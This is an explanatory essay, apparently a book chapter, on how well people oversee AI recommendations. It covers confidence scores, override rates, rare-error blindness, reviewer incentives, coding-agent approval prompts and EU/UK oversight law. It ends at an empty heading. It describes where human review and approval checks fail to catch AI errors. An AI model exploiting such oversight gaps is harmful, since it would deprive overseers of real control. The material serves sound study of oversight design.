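*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured people's confidence in an AI's answers separately from their confidence in their own. The 192 participants, none of whom had medical jobs, each received eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or follow links before choosing between two options. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, a third saw a score for each word, and a fourth saw no scores. Each pair of numbers in the table gives average confidence on a five-point scale, first when the AI was right and then when it was wrong.

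| Uncertainty shown | Confidence in the AI's answer | Confidence in own answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 / 2.80 | 4.48 / 4.08 | 53% | 18% | 0.99 |
| For the whole answer | 3.91 / 3.09 | 4.29 / 3.88 | 44% | 23% | 0.57 |
| For each step | 3.72 / 3.15 | 4.05 / 3.81 | 49% | 18% | 0.89 |
| For each word | 4.14 / 3.18 | 4.36 / 3.98 | 42% | 12% | 0.97 |

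When the AI was wrong, participants in every group lost more confidence in its answer than in their own. Those who saw no scores still rated their confidence in their own answers above 4 out of 5, although nearly half of those answers were wrong. The CSIRO participants who missed the most errors were also no less confident than the others.

None of the confidence displays improved accuracy. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more, mainly by lowering their threshold for accepting an answer. People shown a score for the whole answer had the lowest d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not significant. Scores for each step led people to search the web less, perhaps because they felt the steps had already been checked.

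This is a weak test of good confidence scores. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models' confidence scores are often too high. They also balanced the questions by whether the AI was correct and how uncertain it was. If high and low uncertainty were equally common among right and wrong answers, the scores could not help anyone identify the wrong ones.

Many AI systems express uncertainty in words. In an earlier experiment cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people rated an AI's chance of being correct at 56 out of 100 on average when it hedged and 78 when it used generic wording. A lower average may only mean that people doubted all the AI's answers more, including the correct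 ones.

Words also convey confidence less precisely than numbers. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people attach very different probabilities to the same expression of likelihood, and language models tend to assign these expressions higher probabilities than people do. A model might therefore use "likely" for an outcome it assigns a probability of 80%, and the assessor might take it to mean 70%.

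The AI's stated confidence can also change the reviewer's own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. An assessor who feels sure of a refusal that the AI presented with 98% confidence may therefore be counting the AI's confidence twice, because their own certainty may partly come from it.

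### Choosing which files to open

When an AI's confidence scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well, reviewers can spend their limited time on the cases most likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that such an AI helps people make better decisions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, adds that it can help more than a more accurate AI whose confidence is a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

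Suppose the assessor has time to open 200 of the 1,000 files, and that opening a file always shows whether the recommendation is right. She will find about 20 of the 100 errors if she picks files at random, but 84 if she opens the 200 that the software rates at 58%. Software that made 150 errors could be the better choice if 120 of them were among its 200 least confident recommendations. Checking those 200 would leave 30 errors, compared with about 80 if she checked 200 of the more accurate software's recommendations at random.

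But 16 of the 800 recommendations rated at 98% are wrong, and she never opens those files. In the Google DeepMind study, routing by confidence similarly kept over half of the errors from reaching people.

Confident errors may also repeatedly affect the same people. If the software misreads a box on one plumbing firm's form as "gradual leak", it could wrongly refuse that firm's customers with high confidence every time. The assessor could also check a random 100 of the 800 files. She would find only about two of the 16 errors, but the insurer would have some evidence of whether recommendations given with 98% confidence were still right 98% of the time.

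## The power to override and what the law assumes about it

Suppose the assessor opens the plumber's report and finds that the pipe burst. To override the recommendation, she needs her employer's permission, a control that works before the refusal letter goes out, and time to use it. She also has to be able to use it without harming her position. None of these help her if she doesn't know that the recommendation is wrong.

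Gaube and colleagues say that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. If the assessor recognises 40 of 100 wrong refusals and acts on three quarters of them, she stops 30. An easier override button or a manager more tolerant of overrides could raise that to at most 40, the number she recognises. Control doesn't guarantee action either, since the Greek teachers left errors partly uncorrected.

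### The cost of disagreeing

Employers sometimes deliberately make overriding harder by asking for a written reason or a supervisor's approval. This discourages careless overrides, but also justified ones. Fear of blame can have the same effect without any formal rule. A bail judge who releases someone against a computer's advice has no one to share the blame with if that person commits a crime.

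In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. Albright considers this consistent with the recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes. If so, a recommendation can change a judge's decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant.

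Elections can also make a visible mistake more damaging for a judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little, so the extra deference doesn't seem to have made the judges better at deciding whom to release.

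### What an override rate can show

Organisations can easily count overrides, but the count mixes two rates. If p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, C the catch rate and F the false rejection rate, then

override rate = p × C + (1 − p) × F

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and three assessors each override 50, so each has an override rate of 5%. The first overrides the 50 wrong ones. The second picks 50 at random and stops two or three errors. The third overrides 50 correct recommendations and stops none.

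The override rate is a little more informative if the insurer knows how often the software is wrong. If 100 recommendations are wrong and an assessor overrides only 50, at least half of the errors got through. A low override rate can therefore show that review is failing, but even a high one can't show that it is working. In the experiment on occupations, highlighting gender-related words led people to override more often without making them more accurate.

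Some regulators nevertheless treat frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, under which decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. The guidance targets people who approve everything without looking, but an assessor reviewing very accurate software should also agree with it nearly all the time. An insurer could satisfy the guidance by telling assessors to reject more recommendations, which would lower their threshold for rejection without improving their ability to tell incorrect recommendations from correct ones.

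Approval prompts in AI coding agents raise the same problem. These agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask for permission before steps that could do damage. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a programmer who judges every request perfectly approves 99.9% of them, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the programmer reads the prompts, or whether the rejected requests were the harmful ones. To find out, a developer could plant harmful requests in a safe test environment and count how many of them programmers reject.

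A prompt can also let a programmer approve or refuse a command whose effects they can't predict. Refusing has an immediate drawback, because the agent stops working.

### What the rules require

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green warns that an organisation could avoid this restriction by adding a person who merely approves the computer's decisions.

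In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A lender therefore doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee formally make the final decision.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a different test. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement by how many errors the human reviewer catches.

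The EU's AI Act covers more of what a reviewer needs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's main provision on oversight, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee them must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

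| Provision | What it requires | What kind of requirement it is |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions | Human participation |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, or the decision counts as solely automated | Human participation of some quality |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) to (c) | Means to understand the system, interpret it and stay aware of automation bias | Support for the reviewer's judgement |
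| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Means to disregard, override, reverse or stop | A power |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate confirmation by two people for certain biometric identifications | An act of checking |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Qualifications, a power and resources |

None of these provisions sets a minimum catch rate or requires testing whether reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Article 14's phrase about effective oversight comes closest, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of effectiveness. But an organisation could offer a manual, a training course and a stop button as that evidence. Being aware of automation bias is weak protection, since Skitka's students followed just as many wrong directives when told they must verify them.

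The rule on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, is stricter because it requires people to check the results. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

If each person rejects 40% of wrong identifications and 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, two people together reject 64% of the wrong ones and about 10% of the correct ones. Their joint d′ is about 1.65, compared with 1.39 for one person. If the same resemblances always fool both people, the second person adds nothing. The rule requires separate verification, which helps, but two people comparing the same pair of photographs may still make the same mistakes.

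These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

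The same regulation relaxed a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure sufficient "AI literacy", but now only have to take measures to support its development.

Louise Yorke's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, shows how much the details of a review rule can matter. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by policy topic, using eight slightly different set-ups that were all between 68% and 70% accurate. A rule sending outputs that scored below 0.99 to a human would have referred 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another. Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but let organisations make important choices about measures and thresholds. A public body could therefore promise human review of doubtful cases while its staff review almost none of them.

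### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for meaningful human involvement. Green argues that these policies rely on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the research contradicts this assumption. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

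He then argues that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable. Officials who would never let an algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person has the last word. If something goes wrong, they can blame that person. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed poor investigative work. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully but had not chosen the system.

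Green's main legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, when passing sentence. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against errors in the score, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. This objection is slightly overstated, since a score could properly affect the outcome in a few borderline cases without determining any sentence by itself. But the court had no evidence that judges could use the score in this way and still recognise when it was wrong.

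Green argues that some systems, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they were accurate, and that better oversight would make them harder to oppose. Experiments on reviewers can't settle that argument, but two studies of real decisions bear on the empirical claim that people can't provide quality control.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, based on predictions of whether a child would be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement was 18 or more, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

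The county later discovered that a fault had entered zeros for some of the model's inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the displayed scores and the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

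Workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They therefore overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. These rates imply a d′ of at least 0.24, which is low. Workers did better when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases displayed at 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with underestimated scores and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others.

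The workers had three advantages over the claims assessor who sees only a recommendation. They had heard the call, which the model had not used, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct values even when the model had received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these advantages probably all helped, but they can't separate the effects because the county changed none of these conditions. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

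The study doesn't show that the workers knew the scores were faulty. A worker who heard an alarming call and read a worrying history could order an investigation without suspecting the software. Whether the worker noticed the fault hardly matters for the child, but it matters for the county because correcting single cases doesn't repair the software. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues recommend further layers of oversight, including developers who monitor how a system behaves across many cases.

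When investigation should have been mandatory, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Yet they investigated 71% of such cases after the tool arrived, up from 58% before. It is hard to see how the displayed score produced this increase if it made no difference to workers' decisions. The cases with the worst errors may have been unusual, or the tool may have changed how workers approached serious reports in general.

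### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

The evidence from bail courts is much less favourable to human discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for defendants with the highest score for new crime. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, with rates of about 12% for recommendations to release and more than half for recommendations to detain.

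A strict judge will override more recommendations to release than a lenient one, even if both rank the defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many would have misbehaved if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. This removes the effect of the judge's strictness and leaves the difference in how well the judge and the algorithm distinguish high-risk defendants from low-risk ones.

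Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The city assigned cases to about 60 judges roughly at random within each shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

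Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The better judges could not have been identified from their override rates, because they overrode about as often as the worse judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

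The better and worse judges all received the same kind of report, which included details that the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges, where the defendant lived and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. They usually decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Their results seem to have differed because they used different details. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the officer's concerns. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants.

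The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling, so some of their success may come from reducing misconduct directly rather than from predicting it.

The two studies used different standards. The hotline workers did well because they deviated more from scores that a fault had corrupted, and they had the correct records. The judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working as intended, in a task that required predicting future outcomes. The hotline workers might have failed that test too. Both results make sense if an override helps when the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks or has misread, and knows how to interpret it.

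### Testing reviewers before relying on them

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The agency would test the arrangement first with members of the public and then with its own staff in simulated cases, publish its reasons, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring overrides afterwards. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove people from decisions. He accepts that better design might improve oversight, but considers it an open question how much.

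His test would require an agency to show both that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually decide better with AI than without it, so an algorithm could meet the second requirement while failing the first. The agency might then keep a less accurate human process because its staff couldn't catch enough of a more accurate system's mistakes. Keeping that process may be right when the system's mistakes are grave or repeatedly affect the same people, but it is harder to defend when unaided staff make more mistakes of the same kind.

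Average results can also mislead. A test of the bail judges as a group would support taking away their power to override, including from the tenth who used it well. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. This requires measuring each reviewer's skill, which takes many cases. If a reviewer catches 40% of errors in the long run, a test with 100 planted errors would give an estimate between about 32% and 48% nine times in ten.

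## Rare errors, time pressure and the order of judgement

Experimenters usually make an AI err far more often than an employer would accept. The AI gave wrong advice on 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and on half of the claims in the Copenhagen one. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI suggested diagnoses while physicians talked to simulated patients, and it was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations (36%). The physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of those. When the AI's wrong suggestion was hidden from them, they made the same mistake 40% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

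If a deployed system errs in 1% of cases, an assessor will see about one wrong recommendation in every 100 files. The share of errors she catches may differ from the share caught in a study where every second or third recommendation is wrong.

### Rare targets

People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the original experiment, published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the task as artificial baggage screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

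The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases as one set. The service missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than the six radiologists did in the later session. The cancers were the same, so harder images can't explain the difference. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate in the hospital experiment as high as 30%.

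People miss rare targets partly because their threshold for reporting one rises. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them but also raise fewer false alarms. They also answer "absent" sooner and look at fewer of the objects in each image. This shorter search is a separate problem, because people can't recognise a weapon they haven't looked at.

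A higher threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. For the assessor with a d′ of 1.39, who considers a missed error nine times as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold is 0 when one recommendation in ten is wrong, and she catches 76% of the errors. When only one in 100 is wrong, her best threshold rises to about 1.73 and she catches only 15%, although her ability and priorities are the same. A threshold of 0 would remain the best only if she considered a missed error 99 times as bad as a false rejection.

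An AI's mistakes can be much rarer than the disease it looks for. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. If the figure is four and the AI misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist will encounter, on average, one missed cancer for every 2,500 women screened.

Wolfe's searchers had no AI advice, so his figures can't predict a reviewer's catch rate. A recommendation may draw the reviewer's attention to the right place or give them another reason to stop looking. But the effect is widespread. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects airport screeners and drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, and that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

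Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences*, the only one that increased the detection of rare targets was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. False alarms rose too, as they would if the bursts mainly lowered people's threshold for reporting a target.

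### More files than hours

An AI that drafts recommendations quickly can also leave people less time to review each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review in a given period, L is the time needed to review one item properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. At 15 minutes each, the insurer's 1,000 files would take 250 hours. A team with 125 hours could review half of them properly or give each file half the time it needs.

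Naito cites evidence that when promotion reduces the hours patent examiners have for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Searching less and approving more would be dangerous in any review step, because approving an item is usually the quickest way to finish it.

Hiring more reviewers may bring only temporary relief. If the workload grows by 30% a year, a single doubling of capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns institutions that must accept whatever people send them, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. It applies less to hospitals, where patient numbers are more predictable. Insurers are somewhere in between, since they can't control how many claims arise but do decide how many each assessor handles. The formula is also a hypothesis that nobody has calibrated against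 real review.

### Paying people to stay alert

A reviewer with enough time also needs a reason to check files that are nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that employers have to pay more for this vigilance as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A manager may rationally respond by delaying a better AI, using it without review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

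Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics. Let p be the probability that the AI is wrong, e the reviewer's effort, q(e) the chance that this effort exposes an error, and k(e) what the effort costs her. If she earns a reward R for each correct output, her expected gain per file is

R × [1 − p × (1 − q(e))] − k(e)

A little more effort raises her expected pay by R × p × q′(e) and her cost by k′(e), where the primes mark rates of change. She stops adding effort when these two amounts are equal. If p halves, R must double to keep her working equally hard.

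Suppose that opening the plumber's report takes effort the assessor values at $5 and always reveals any error in the recommendation. She gains by opening it only if the reward for a correct decision, multiplied by the chance that the recommendation is wrong, exceeds $5. The reward must therefore be more than $50 when one recommendation in ten is wrong, $500 when one in 100 is wrong and $5,000 when one in 1,000 is wrong. The insurer pays this reward on almost every file, because almost every recommendation is right whether or not she checks. If a wrong refusal does $3,000 of harm and 1% of recommendations are wrong, opening the report prevents $30 of harm on average for $5 of effort, but an insurer that pays for accuracy would have to offer more than $500 a file to make it worth her while.

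More elaborate payment rules don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that any rule based only on accuracy, including a bonus for a good overall record, requires pay that grows without limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks fail for the same reason, since most of the files they cover are correct.

The proof assumes that pay can never be negative. A $500 fine for each missed error would give the assessor the same incentive at a 1% error rate and cost the insurer little, but the insurer would first have to find the errors she missed. The model also leaves out false rejections and assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many professionals would check carefully without a bonus, which may weaken the paradox. But the radiologists in Evans's experiment presumably cared about their patients, and the service still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

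Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call sentinel tasks, and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of files and pays slightly more than $250 for each one caught, opening a report is worth slightly more than $5 to the assessor, however rarely the AI errs. The bonuses cost the insurer about $5 a file instead of $500. This works only if the assessor can't tell planted errors from natural ones, because otherwise she will check the suspicious-looking files and approve the rest.

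Rewards affect how people search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But a target's frequency influenced them more than its reward did.

### An AI that got steadily worse

Errors may be rare for months and then become common, for example after a faulty software update. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a change. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it correctly classified nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third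 ten and none of the last ten.

In the last block, the researchers also added a clue that something had gone badly wrong. The on-screen graph of the sound came from a different recording.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. At the start, participants with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Later they outperformed the failing AI, but did worse than people who had not yet seen its answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

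Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think for themselves. It did not improve accuracy overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

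That 12.5-point gap is weaker evidence of harm than its size suggests. With 24 people in each group and the reported spread of scores, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 27 points, which includes zero. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first is a reliable safeguard, but it doesn't establish that judging first makes people perform worse.

The participants had not lost the ability to classify heart sounds. The accuracy of their first judgements, made before they saw the AI's answer, did not fall significantly across the blocks, although their confidence did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted an AI that they had heard was 96% accurate.

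Such doubt can be reasonable in a single case. If a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the AI will be right in six of every seven disagreements. Over many cases, however, a rise in disagreements can signal a problem. This physician would normally disagree with the AI in about two of every ten cases, but in about eight of every ten if the AI were always wrong. A hospital that records physicians' first judgements could use software to detect such a jump, even if no physician notices it and nobody yet knows who is right.

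The experiment compressed a decline that might take months into 40 recordings, always in the same order. The researchers can't separate the effects of the mismatched graphs and of an AI that was always wrong. The experiment also doesn't show how people handle rare errors, because half of all the recommendations were wrong. Participants missed many errors even though they were common.

### Does judging first help?

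Schlicker and colleagues' result conflicts with the best-known experiment on the subject. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance on AI. The two studies used different tasks, and Schlicker and colleagues measured overall accuracy rather than over-reliance, which can fall simply because people become more reluctant to accept any recommendation.

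Results differ for other professionals who make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The dermatologists in Küper's study, who rated each lesion first, mostly kept their right answers when the AI was wrong. But the Milan radiologists followed altered advice about as often whether or not they had recorded a reading first. An insurer therefore can't assume that an assessor who must type "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the recommendation will keep a correct answer.

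The first judgement also takes time on every file, and its quality depends on what the assessor looked at. If she typed "refuse" after glancing at the stains in the photographs, the AI's agreement will reassure her even though neither judgement was based on the plumber's report.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Neither person sees the AI's answer before judging, so neither has to decide whether to believe it.

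The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice on ten data sets, which contained more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, fake videos, news headlines and other material. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45. The improvement was largest for people who did worst without help (8 points) and smallest for those who did best (1.9 points).

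On the cases that the AI got wrong, however, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and about 17 points less accurate than people without it. Because every decision had two options, lower accuracy on these cases means a lower catch rate. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and on those cases the tree was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice.

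The difference comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who saw its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people who saw its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in 47% of these cases, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does.

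Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing answers from earlier experiments, so nobody acted as a tie-breaker. Someone who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might look harder. The first person would judge every case, and the second would also have to judge between 22% and 49% of them, depending on the data set. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the second role. The tree also depends on people being able to do the task. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, which unaided people identified correctly only 51% of the time.

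When the AI's errors are rare, the tree can do more harm than good. Both people must disagree with the AI to overrule it. If each is right 80% of the time and all mistakes are independent, they stop 64% of the AI's errors (0.8 × 0.8) and reject 4% of its correct answers (0.2 × 0.2). Suppose ten of the insurer's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The first assessor disagrees with the AI on 206 files. After the second assessor judges those files, the insurer has stopped about six errors and rejected about 40 correct recommendations.

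The outcome is much better if the second assessor can settle each dispute by opening the plumber's report. The AI is wrong about eight of the 206 disputed files, and she can correct all eight without rejecting its recommendation on any of the other 198. Two errors remain, in files where the first assessor and the AI made the same mistake.

### Dividing the cases

The tree requires a person to judge every case, but an employer could let the AI decide some cases alone. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to decide which ones. They measured V(x), the share of cases people judge correctly when they see the AI's estimate x of the probability that a statement is true. The AI alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Under their method, a person receives the case only if V(x) is higher.

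Online participants checked statements based on Wikipedia with estimates from GPT-4o, which had no access to the web. When the AI was completely uncertain (an estimate of 50%), people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it. The researchers then tested several arrangements with new participants. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

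| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People who don't see the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the cases was slightly more accurate than showing people the AI's estimate every time, and it took less than half as much of people's time. Showing the estimate for the remaining uncertain cases added almost nothing.

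People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely uncertain. Some of those statements may have been easier, but when the AI put the probability of truth above 75%, people who saw that estimate spent about seven seconds less than people who didn't. The difference was only about one second when the estimate was between 25% and 75%. Spending less effort reduced accuracy only modestly. Participants gave the AI's estimate nearly the right weight, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of their reluctance to follow it to overconfidence in their own information. An earlier study of radiologists, by Agarwal and other colleagues, found the reverse.

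People have much less to contribute when the AI is better. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Sol alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division would still send 13.9% of them to people, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions from V(x), not results of a new experiment with people. Sol may also be more accurate than the figures suggest, because the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

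This method maximises the share of right answers and treats all mistakes as equally bad. An insurer that considers a wrong refusal worse than a wrong payment would have to send more of the AI's refusals to human reviewers. As in the Google DeepMind study, reviewers never see the AI's confident errors.

### Choosing the reviewers

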